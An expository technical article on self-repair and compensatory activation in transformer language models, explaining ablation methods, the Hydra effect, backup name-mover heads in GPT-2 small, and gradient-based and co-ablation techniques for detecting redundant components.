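# Compensatory activation in neural networks: why blocking an output pathway can increase activity elsewhere

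## What can be blocked, what can rise, and where an effect can travel

Compensatory activation is a rise in activity in one part of a neural network after something blocks another part or the output it helps produce. Most of what researchers know about it comes from transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Researchers often remove a component from these models to see what stops working. If other components compensate, the experiment understates what the removed one was doing. A related concern is that a model instructed not to mention a subject may comply but still represent it in its activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output), where it could continue to influence the text.

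Two results show how much the cases can differ. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, works out which of two people in a sentence receives a drink. Disabling all the components they had found copying the right name into the answer reduced the model's preference for that name by only 5%. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to describe an Arctic scene without mentioning white bears, and tried similar bans on other concepts. The forbidden words never appeared, but a simple classifier could detect the concepts in the model's activations far more easily than when the prompt didn't mention them.

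The two experiments changed and measured different things, so their results shouldn't be treated as one phenomenon. Wang and colleagues removed part of GPT-2 small and compared the model on the same sentence with and without it. With that part removed, other components contributed more to the answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati compared two prompts in Llama and found that a classifier's reading rose. Whether either result should be called "compensation" depends on such details.

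### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. The vector starts out as a learned code for the token. Each layer then reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer writes there stays until a later layer cancels it. With $z_t^l$ for the stream at position $t$ after layer $l$,

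$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ that of its MLP.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give the current position and each earlier one, then copies a transformed version of the information there into the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add together.

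The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons and processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron as a pattern detector with a fixed output vector. The neuron measures how closely the stream matches a stored pattern, passes that score through a nonlinear function, multiplies its output vector by the resulting number, and adds the product to the stream.

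A normalisation step rescales the stream's vector before each block reads it and again before the output. RMSNorm divides a vector of $d$ numbers by its root mean square, $\sigma(z)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i z_i^2}$; the older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first. Because every component's contribution is divided by the same number, changing one contribution can alter the effective size of all the others.

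Finally an unembedding matrix converts the normalised vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum of everything the components wrote, each logit is a sum too. Leaving out constants, the logit of token $w$ is

$$\text{logit}_w = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_c c\cdot u_w$$

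where $c$ runs over the components' outputs at that position and $u_w$ is the token's column of the unembedding matrix. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities alone, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, deal with this by centring the logits around zero. Wang and colleagues take the difference between the two names.

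### Four ways of blocking

Ablation overwrites a component's output while the network is running. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input (resample ablation). Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which kept information about sentence structure and removed information about who gets the drink.

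Removing or steering a direction edits the stream or a component's output and leaves every component running. Both methods rest on the hypothesis that a model encodes a concept as a direction, given by a unit vector $u$, so that more of the concept means a larger value of $h\cdot u$ in the activation $h$. To remove the concept, one subtracts the part of $h$ along $u$, giving $h' = h-(h\cdot u)\,u$. To steer, one adds a multiple of $u$, using a negative multiple to reduce the concept. Ferrando and colleagues also describe replacing $h\cdot u$ with its value from another input. Removing $u$ from the stream erases what many heads and neurons have written along $u$ but keeps whatever else they wrote. If the edit is made at only one layer, later layers can write along $u$ again.

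An instruction that forbids something adds tokens to the prompt without overwriting anything in the network. These tokens usually include the name of the forbidden thing, and the network processes a different input from start to finish. Ramnauth and Scassellati tried to avoid naming the forbidden thing by using indirect bans, which ruled out "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" without using the word "bear". These bans still put a description of a bear into the prompt.

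The sampler, the software that picks the next token, bans a token by setting its logit to minus infinity after the network has computed the logits. Softmax then gives that token zero probability and spreads the freed probability over the rest. The ban doesn't change the network's weights or the activations that produced the original logits.

### Four things that can rise

The simplest quantity is activation size, meaning the length of a vector or the value of a neuron. It does not show what the activity is for.

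A probe gives a more specific reading. It is a small classifier trained on activations from texts that contain a concept and texts that lack it. The usual kind computes $w\cdot h+b$ for learned $w$ and $b$, then maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so only the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ affects the reading. A high reading means that the concept can be recovered from the activations, but it does not show whether any later layer uses it. Ramnauth and Scassellati make the same point about their own results, which they call correlational.

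A component's direct effect on a token is its term in the sum above, $c\cdot u_w/\sigma$. It measures how much the component's write to the residual stream directly raises or lowers that token's logit, and excludes any effect the component has through later components.

A component's causal importance is how much the output changes when we remove the component and let everything after it respond. It depends on the state of the rest of the network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that two components can have the same activation and the same gradient, and neither has an effect when ablated alone, yet one becomes important after certain other components are removed and the other never does. Single-component measurements on the intact network therefore cannot distinguish them.

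These quantities can move in opposite directions, as a small example shows. Suppose the final stream has two numbers, and component A writes (3, 0) while component B writes (0, 4). The stream is then (3, 4), with length 5. Suppose also that normalisation divides by the length (RMSNorm differs only by a constant factor) and that the token of interest has the unembedding vector (0, 1). B's direct effect on that token is 4/5, or 0.8. If A's output is set to zero, the stream becomes (0, 4), its length drops to 4, and B's direct effect rises to 4/4, or 1.0.

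So activity in the stream shrank by a fifth while B's direct effect grew by a quarter, although B wrote the same vector both times. The reading from a probe tuned to the first number would also have fallen. This also happens outside toy examples. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated a head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and looked at the tokens where the head's direct effect had been largest. On nearly all of them the divisor shrank, which enlarges the remaining components' contributions.

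In the white-bear experiment, a different pair of measures moved in opposite directions. Compared with prompts that left the concept out, the probe's reading rose, while the share of answers that used the forbidden words fell from 10% to zero. Someone who reported only "concept activity" could therefore describe either a rise or a fall.

### Where an effect can travel

The layer equation limits where an intervention can have an effect. The attention output $a_t^l$ depends on the stream one layer down, at position $t$ and earlier positions, because a mask stops heads from reading ahead. The MLP output $m_t^l$ depends on position $t$ alone. Within a single run through the network, overwriting a value at layer $k$ and position $s$ can therefore change only computations later in the stack, at position $s$ or after it. McGrath and colleagues build this into their method. When they ablate one layer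 and re-measure the contribution of every other, any layer that isn't downstream keeps exactly the contribution it had.

Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none of them can respond to the loss of another. In many models the MLP comes after the heads of its own layer and can respond to them, but in the Pythia models it runs in parallel with them and can't. Rushing and Nanda make use of this parallel design in Pythia-160M. Only the final normalisation follows a head in the model's last layer, so anything that offsets the head's loss there must come from the change in the normalisation's divisor.

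A component can directly affect the next-token logits only at the last position, because the logits are computed from the residual stream there. A component at an earlier position can influence them only if an attention head carries its output forward.

All of this describes one forward pass, a single run through the layers. To write a text, the model runs repeatedly, each time with the newly chosen token added to the end. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out that information then has two routes from one position to a later one. Attention carries it upwards, from a layer at one position to the next layer at a later one. The chosen token carries it from the top of the network back to the bottom, but can carry very little, about 17 bits per token with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

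An earlier layer can therefore respond to an ablation above it only at later tokens, and only if the ablation changed the text. This is easy to check. If the intact and ablated models are given the same fixed text, every layer below the ablation must have identical activations at every position, up to rounding error. If activations rise in those layers while their weights are unchanged, someone has compared different inputs or made a mistake.

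A sampler ban has the least reach. It acts on logits after the pass that produced them is over, so it cannot raise any activity in that pass. Suppose the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token. If the banned token would not have been chosen anyway, the ban has no effect. If it would have been, a substitute enters the text and the network processes that instead. For example, if "bear" is banned after "a large white", the model may carry on with "predator that hunts seals on the ice". Bear-related activity could well run high over those words, since they describe a bear. But the same text entered without a ban would produce the same activations, so the rise is a response to the text.

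An instruction enters the network as input tokens, so it can change activations at any layer, but only at its own token positions and later ones. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's sample white-bear prompts, the ban follows the sentence that sets the scene, so the activations over the scene-setting words are the same with or without the ban. Any difference a probe detects must therefore come from the words of the ban, which include the forbidden name or a description of it, or from later positions.

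Further training is the other way a lower layer can change. Gradient descent can adjust weights throughout the network, so if training continues with a component disabled, the layers below it may compute something different even on text the model processed before. However, comparing activity before and after that training means comparing two networks with different weights.

Some newer designs relax the rule about layers. Tirosh and colleagues train a model called LIFT that feeds its output distribution, truncated to the 1,024 most likely tokens, into the bottom of the network at the next position, rather than only the chosen token. An ablation near the top of such a model could change activity in the lower layers one token later, even if the chosen token stayed the same. Nearly all the evidence on compensation comes from standard transformers, which have no such path.

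## Measuring self-repair after a component is removed

When Wang and colleagues disabled the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, other components made up for most of the loss. Researchers measure this kind of compensation by comparing the actual drop in the output with the drop that would occur if nothing later in the network reacted.

### The formulas

Suppose a component's output on some prompt is $c$, and an ablation replaces it with $\tilde c$. The total effect on the logit of token $w$ is the component's causal importance, written as a signed difference between the two runs:

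$$\text{TE} = \text{logit}_w^{\text{ablated}} - \text{logit}_w^{\text{clean}}$$

For the direct effect, one holds all the other components at their values from the intact run, along with the divisor $\sigma$ of the final normalisation. Only the component's own term in the logit sum then changes, so the logit loses

$$D = \frac{(c-\tilde c)\cdot u_w}{\sigma}$$

With zero ablation, $D$ is simply the component's direct effect. With resample ablation it is usually close to that, because a head's output on an unrelated text rarely favours the right token for this one. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the actual change and the change expected from the direct effect alone, which is $-D$:

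$$\text{self-repair} = \text{TE} - (-D) = (\text{logit}_w^{\text{ablated}} - \text{logit}_w^{\text{clean}}) + D$$

Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits directly to the correct token, whose logit is 9.0. If nothing else in the network changed, zeroing the head would lower the logit to 7.0. Instead, it falls to 8.3, a drop of 0.7. Self-repair is therefore $-0.7 + 2.0 = 1.3$ logits, or 65% of the head's direct contribution.

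The 1.3 is a net figure, which can combine gains and losses from the same ablation. For example, a later head could add 1.0 more than before, an MLP could subtract 0.3 instead of 0.8, another head could add 0.3 less than before, and a change in the normalisation could add 0.1. Losses like the second head's are common because many heads supply information that later components need. If the losses outweigh the gains, self-repair is negative. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage" when the ablated head's direct effect was positive.

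Even a score of 100% doesn't show that a later component replaced the ablated one. In a toy model from McGrath and colleagues, an early component writes a signal $u$, and a later component reacts in one of two ways. In the first version, the later component always subtracts whatever the early one wrote, so the output is 0 with or without the early component. In the second, the later component writes 0 while the early one works and $u$ when it is ablated, so the output is $u$ in both cases. Ablating the early component removes a direct effect of $u$ without changing the output, so both versions score 100%, but the later component replaces the lost signal only in the second. The two versions can be distinguished by the later component's contribution in the intact model, which is $-u$ in the first and 0 in the second.

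### Ablating whole layers: the Hydra study

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, and cut each one off before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured the logit of the model's top-ranked token. They then resample-ablated each layer at the last position, replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and averaged the results. The results varied widely between replacements, but on average the replacements brought the layer's direct effect close to zero.

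The researchers expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they looked at how the other layers' direct effects changed after each ablation.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one sample prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They conceded that the name is loose, partly because the output still falls on average.

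In the intact model, several of the later MLP layers lower the logit of the leading token. When an attention layer that promoted the token was removed, they lowered it less. This makes the logit higher than predicted if the later layers had not responded, just as it is when a later attention layer increases its contribution, so both responses count as repair.

For each attention layer, the researchers fitted a straight line across the full dataset relating the summed response of later layers to the direct effect removed. At middle layers, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit. The line fit best at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. The slope stayed below one at every layer past the 13th, so the repair was typically incomplete. The relation did not hold at either end of the network, because the earliest layers had almost no direct effect to restore and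 the last ones had few layers after them that could respond.

The response also changed with depth. After ablations in early layers, attention compensated more than the MLPs did. By layer 22, the MLPs' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that had been suppressing the leading token. The study's tightest fit therefore mostly reflects MLPs suppressing that token less, with little sign that other attention heads took over the removed component's role.

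### Ablating single heads on ordinary text

The Hydra study removed entire attention layers and used one narrow type of prompt. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated individual heads on The Pile, the large, mixed text dataset used to train the Pythia models. They tested several Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, using a million tokens for most of them. For each token, they recorded a head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, resample-ablated the head, and measured how much that logit changed.

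Each head has a substantial direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. By this measure, many heads in the later layers of every model family showed some self-repair, so the effect isn't limited to factual recall or to removing a whole layer. The repair was again incomplete, because ablating one of these heads usually still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount.

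Self-repair can vary widely between tokens. In Pythia-410M, head 6 of layer 20 appears to be repaired on average, but the amount on individual tokens ranges from very little to more than the whole loss. When repair exceeds the loss, the model does better on that token without the head. For head 14 in the same layer, the direct effect is often large but has no clear relation to the drop after ablation. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the correlation in the Hydra study was poor because removing entire layers is so drastic, but the correlation was also poor for single heads.

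This variation can make average percentages misleading. In a made-up example, nine tokens each show 20% repair. On a tenth token, the head's direct effect is only 0.02 logits, and the logit rises by 0.1 after the ablation. Self-repair on that token is 0.12 logits, or 600%, which brings the average over all ten to 78%. When Rushing and Nanda calculated percentages, they kept only the tokens with large direct effects and capped each value between 0 and 100%. Capping can also distort the average. If three tokens in ten are overcorrected and the other seven get no repair, the capped average is 30%, even though no token shows close to 30% repair.

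Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the final normalisation and part to a few neurons whose opposition weakens. They concluded that one mechanism was unlikely to explain all of it. They were less worried about the effect on finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. The main risk is that a researcher may wrongly include or leave out borderline components if repair differs between them.

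### What later work confirms and disputes

All the models in these two studies date from 2023 or earlier, and none has more than about 7 billion parameters. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, confirmed the effect with stricter accounting and then asked whether it holds as models grow. They returned to the two-name sentences and the logit difference that Wang and colleagues had used. After zeroing the heads that retrieve the right name, they split the repair into three parts:

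$$D - H = R + B + N$$

$H$ is the fall in the output, so the left side is self-repair as defined above. $R$ is the reduction in suppression by heads that normally oppose the predicted name, $B$ is the net change across all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ comes from the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, the three parts summed to within 0.004 logits of the total. Zeroing ten heads in that model produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the other components and 0.14 from normalisation.

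To compare model sizes fairly, Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablation until each of six Pythia models lost about 0.8 logits of direct effect. They then tested the models on 2,000 new prompts. The last column below shows the average repair divided by the average direct effect removed, which avoids the problem with token-by-token percentages.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed (logits) | Change in output (logits) | Share restored |
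|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models overcorrected even on average, favouring the right name slightly more after the damage than before it. The three larger ones restored less than half of the lost preference. In a cruder comparison, where the researchers zeroed ten heads in every model, self-repair fell from about 80% at 410M parameters to 29% at 12B.

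They also found repair when they damaged heads without replacing their outputs. In Pythia-410M, they rounded the weights of ten heads to 4-bit precision with deliberately poor settings. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the output fell by only 0.54. They used better settings on OPT, a model family from Meta, where 41% of the damage reached the output in the 125M model and 98% in the 6.7B model.

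Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chinchilla 7B restored around 70% in the Hydra study, while Pythia-6.9B restored 32% here. The experiments differ in task, ablated unit and training, any of which could matter. Gupta and colleagues tested only one trained model at each size, all on template sentences about names, so the trend may not carry over to other abilities.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports similar compensation outside language models, in a hybrid vision model. Its control ablations had the same size and position as the real ones but no relation to what the removed block had computed. The comparison showed that the compensation depended on the block's content and not simply on the size of the disturbance.

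The dispute is about the noise. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reject the view that self-repair is irregular and has no single explanation. They argue that standard ablations remove a different amount of signal on every prompt, so the response naturally varies too. To measure the amount, they pair a true statement with a false one that differs only in the claimed fact. If a neuron has the value $a$ on the statement being tested and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then setting the neuron to $v$ gives a dose of

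$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes everything that distinguishes the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. For a hypothetical neuron with $a=3$, zeroing is a dose of −2 if $a'=1$ and −5 if $a'=2$. Both doses go well past 0, where the signal is gone, and push the neuron towards the opposite answer. Replacing the neuron's value with its average is roughly neutral over a whole dataset but not for each pair. With resampling, the dose depends on which other prompt supplies the value.

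The responses looked much more regular when Ahmad and colleagues controlled the dose. They measured how much each later component contributed to a true-or-false verdict in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 68 of the 81 components they tested, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Most of the 68 components already opposed the signal.

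This is good evidence that uncontrolled doses add noise, but weaker evidence that they explain the scatter on The Pile. Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and read a single answer token. Sentences in ordinary text have no matched partners, so it is hard to define a dose for them.

Studies that use the name "Hydra" can measure self-repair differently. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026), a study of toy models, ablates a layer and reports the largest rise in any later layer. McGrath and colleagues add up the changes in all later layers. If one later layer gains a logit and another loses one, the first method gives a rise of 1 and the second gives 0.

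### What a direct-effect reading misses

Because $D$ is a term in the self-repair formula, an error in $D$ produces an equal error in the self-repair estimate. If $D$ is one logit too high for a head, the estimate is also one logit too high.

This measurement is most useful near the output, because early components work mostly through later layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that it cannot measure such indirect effects, so it can miss even a complete repair. For example, an early head might pass on who a sentence is about, and a second head might take over when the first is removed. Neither head writes directly towards the answer, so $D$ is zero. The answer's logit doesn't change either, so the measured self-repair is zero even though the second head fully replaced the first. Rushing and Nanda list this restriction to direct effects as a strong limitation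 of their work.

Early activity is also hard to translate into tokens. The unembedding matrix is suited to the vectors that reach the end of the network, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that using it on a middle layer assumes the activations are already in that format. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), applying this method to early layers mostly gave tokens from outside the 1,000 most common, which the paper attributes to a failure of the method. A component's term in the final logit sum is still calculated correctly, but it may be a side effect of the component's main function. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes an MLP that matters because a later head uses its output. To see what that MLP contributes, one has to pass its output through the later head's weights before unembedding it.

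Later components may also routinely delete what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues found such a case in a four-layer model in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023). One head in the first layer writes a vector to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in the third layer write in the opposite direction, removing about 90% of it. When they removed the first-layer head's output from the input used to compute those six heads' values, most of the deletion stopped. On average, the part of the six heads' output that depended on the first-layer head cancelled about 61% of that head's apparent contribution to the logits.

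To test whether the remaining contribution was real, Janiak and colleagues used prompts such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The first-layer head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top". Its apparent support for "bottom" stayed the same when they fed it random text in place of the sentence, so it couldn't have been using the sentence to choose the answer. Ablating a head like this would probably produce a high self-repair score, because the six later heads would have less to delete, even though the model had lost little that was useful.

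Normalisation causes another discrepancy, because the formula for $D$ keeps $\sigma$ fixed while deleting a component's output changes it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, therefore calculate the direct effect by subtracting the component from the final stream and normalising again. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the usual fixed-$\sigma$ reading differed from theirs by 49% of the average size of the effect. The difference was zero after they removed the normalisation layers through further training. Under their definition, the part of self-repair that comes directly from removing a head's output and rescaling the rest would belong to the direct effect, so the amount of repair a study finds depends partly on which definition it uses.

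Ahmad and colleagues say that the compensators found so far are late components because direct-effect readings get worse with distance from the output. The choice of what to ablate also favors finding late compensators. Researchers measure repair after ablating components with large direct effects, which are mostly in later layers, and only components after the ablated one can respond. The shortage of known early compensators is therefore poor evidence that early layers don't compensate.

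A more direct test is to ablate a component, hold the suspected compensators at their outputs from the intact run, and let everything after them respond. Any further fall in the output shows how much their adjustment had been preventing, whether directly or through later components. Gupta and colleagues did this in Pythia-12B. After the ablation, the direct effects of all the remaining heads outside the suppressing group rose by a net of only 0.07 logits. When the researchers held the 34 heads with the largest positive responses at their intact-run outputs, the output fell by a further 0.30 logits.

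## Backup heads and redundant paths

The best-documented compensating components in a language model are eight attention heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found them while tracing how the model completes prompts like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the one giving. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

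### How GPT-2 small picks the name

One can solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. Some heads in the early and middle layers detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S for "subject"), move that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output.

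The researchers found the name movers with path patching. For each head, they took its output on a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it into the run on the original sentence, but only along paths to the logits that pass through no other head. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from 0) sharply reduced the lead of "Mary", while patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it. The last two are called negative name movers because they also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

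The heads' weights fit these descriptions. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's representation directly through a name mover's weights, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used a different weight-based method and also classified the three name movers as copying names and the two negative heads as suppressing them.

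To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once, the experiment where the lead fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Several heads that had previously contributed little now had the largest direct effects. They picked eight of these heads that had no other role in the circuit and whose effect exceeded 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers.

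The eight backup heads all respond to this ablation, but they behave differently in the intact model. Four resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second. Wang and colleagues guessed that the response came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Later work disputes whether these heads are dormant before the ablation.

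### Why removing one path at a time hides both

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe this kind of redundancy as an OR gate: a component becomes active if either of two earlier ones supplies its signal. They built a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$, each output 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. A later unit computes

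$$B = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - A_1 - A_2)$$

$B$ is 1 if at least one head is intact and 0 if both are ablated. A researcher who ablates $A_1$ and $A_2$ one at a time sees no change in $B$ and would wrongly conclude that neither head matters. Using the gradient would lead to the same mistake, because $B$ stays at 1 when either head's output changes slightly.

Some search methods permanently remove a component if its removal proves harmless. If they test $A_1$ first, they remove it, then find that $A_2$ has become essential and keep it. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two components, and which one depends on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues saw this arbitrariness in GPT-2 small when they searched for the name circuit 30 times from different random starts, using a method that learns which connections to keep. At 5,000 connections, circuits found by ablation alone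 differed from each other in about 510 more connections than circuits found by their own method.

Their method adds the reverse of damaging one part of a normal run. It starts from a run on an altered sentence and restores one part to its value on the original. In the toy model, restoring either head alone raises $B$ from 0 to 1, so this intervention detects both heads. But it misses inputs to an AND gate, which damaging detects, because a unit that needs both inputs doesn't respond when only one is restored. Chen and colleagues therefore run both interventions and classify each connection by which of them detects it.

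In GPT-2 small, the OR connections into any one component came almost entirely from heads with the same function. For example, several S-inhibition heads fed the same backup name mover, so there is also redundancy before the last step of the circuit. But circuits found with both interventions reproduced the model's output only about as well as ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

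The OR gate also simplifies what the backup heads do. In the toy model, both heads always write the same output, but the backup name movers contribute much more once the name movers are removed. Restoring a backup to its value in the intact run would bring back only its smaller, original contribution, so the reverse intervention could underestimate it too.

Wang and colleagues used the two-path problem to motivate a test they call completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing any subset of its heads should affect the circuit and the whole model alike. Their 26 heads, which included the backups, passed when they removed random subsets or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found some where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original lead, so their account of the circuit was still incomplete.

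### What better gradient estimates recover

The obvious remedy is to ablate components in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. In large models even single ablations can be too expensive, so researchers often estimate them with a method called attribution patching. If a component's output is $c$, its replacement is $\tilde c$, and $L$ is some measure of the model's answer, the estimated effect is

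$$\hat I = (\tilde c - c)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}$$

Computing this estimate for every component takes only two forward passes and one backward pass in total. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies important components that the estimate misses. One cause is self-repair. Suppose replacing a head directly takes away 2.0 logits and later layers restore 1.8, so the true total effect is a loss of 0.2. If the gradient-based estimate of the restored amount is 1.98, which is 10% too high, the estimated total loss is 0.02, and the head falls far down the ranking.

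Their correction, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, which is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its intact value. When the blocked layer is the one that restores the 1.8 logits, the estimated loss is near 2.0. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates so that positive and negative ones can't cancel. Three of the components it recovered stood out. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is what cancellation would produce, but the third had no direct effect.

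The full method, AtP\*, has a second correction for attention weights so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient is nearly zero. It recalculates those weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In a test on attention components in Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the improvement, so cancellation was probably the smaller problem there.

GradDrop can identify a primary component even when later layers compensate for its loss. It doesn't help with the OR gate, because Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the effect of replacing that component alone. By that definition, each head in the toy model contributes nothing, so an estimate of zero is correct. However, their check for missed components sets aside the high-impact ones and replaces random subsets of the rest, which would reveal an OR gate if a subset happened to contain both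 sides.

Gradients can also be a poor guide to a component's importance because they can be too large. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradient size with causal importance in small transformers trained to sort and reverse sequences. It calls components "bloats" if their gradients are too large for their importance and "heroes" if their gradients are too small. Across ten sorting models, the second layer contained 21 bloats and one hero at the middle of three thresholds, while the fourth contained 17 heroes and no bloats. Average gradients were more than three times as large in the second layer as in the fourth. Ye attributes the mismatch to redundancy within layers. A large gradient means that a small change to a component would change the output, but other components may still compensate if it is removed completely. The models were tiny and each learned a single task,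 so it is unclear how far this layer pattern applies to language models.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid searching through every group by starting from components that a researcher already knows. Given a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, they ask which other components become important once $S$ is gone. Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model and $z_M$ the logits after ablating a set $M$. Each candidate $u$ has two effects, one with the primary set in place and one without it:

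$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \qquad\qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$$

The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(\delta z_{u|S}) - E(\delta z_u)$$

To measure size, Gong and colleagues take the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model, and average over prompts:

$$E(v) = \text{average of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

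Subtracting $\bar v$ removes any shift common to all logits. If a head's effect has size 0.01 in the intact model and 0.09 after the primary set is removed, its score is 0.08. A head with an effect of 0.50 in both conditions scores zero despite its larger effect. Scoring the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small takes 283 ablated runs.

The proof that a dormant backup can look just like an irrelevant component in the intact model uses a short formula. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, let $a$ be the backup's activation, and let $w$ be the change that either of them can make to the logits:

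$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,\big]\,w$$

In the intact model $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $a$ is. Ablating the backup therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a$ is $(1-q)w = 0$. An irrelevant component with the same activation also has no ablation effect and no gradient, because it doesn't appear in the formula. Removing the primary set makes $q = 0$, and the bracket equals $a$. The backup then supplies all of $w$, while the irrelevant component still has no effect. When $q$ and $a$ are each 0 or 1, the bracket is their logical OR.

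A second result describes what the two-state comparison picks up. The interaction between two components is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain, $I_{u,s} = \delta z_{\{u,s\}} - \delta z_u - \delta z_s$. Interactions among three or more are defined in the same way, by subtracting everything that smaller groups explain. With two primaries $s_1$ and $s_2$, the change in the candidate's effect is exactly

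$$\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u = I_{u,s_1} + I_{u,s_2} + I_{u,s_1,s_2}$$

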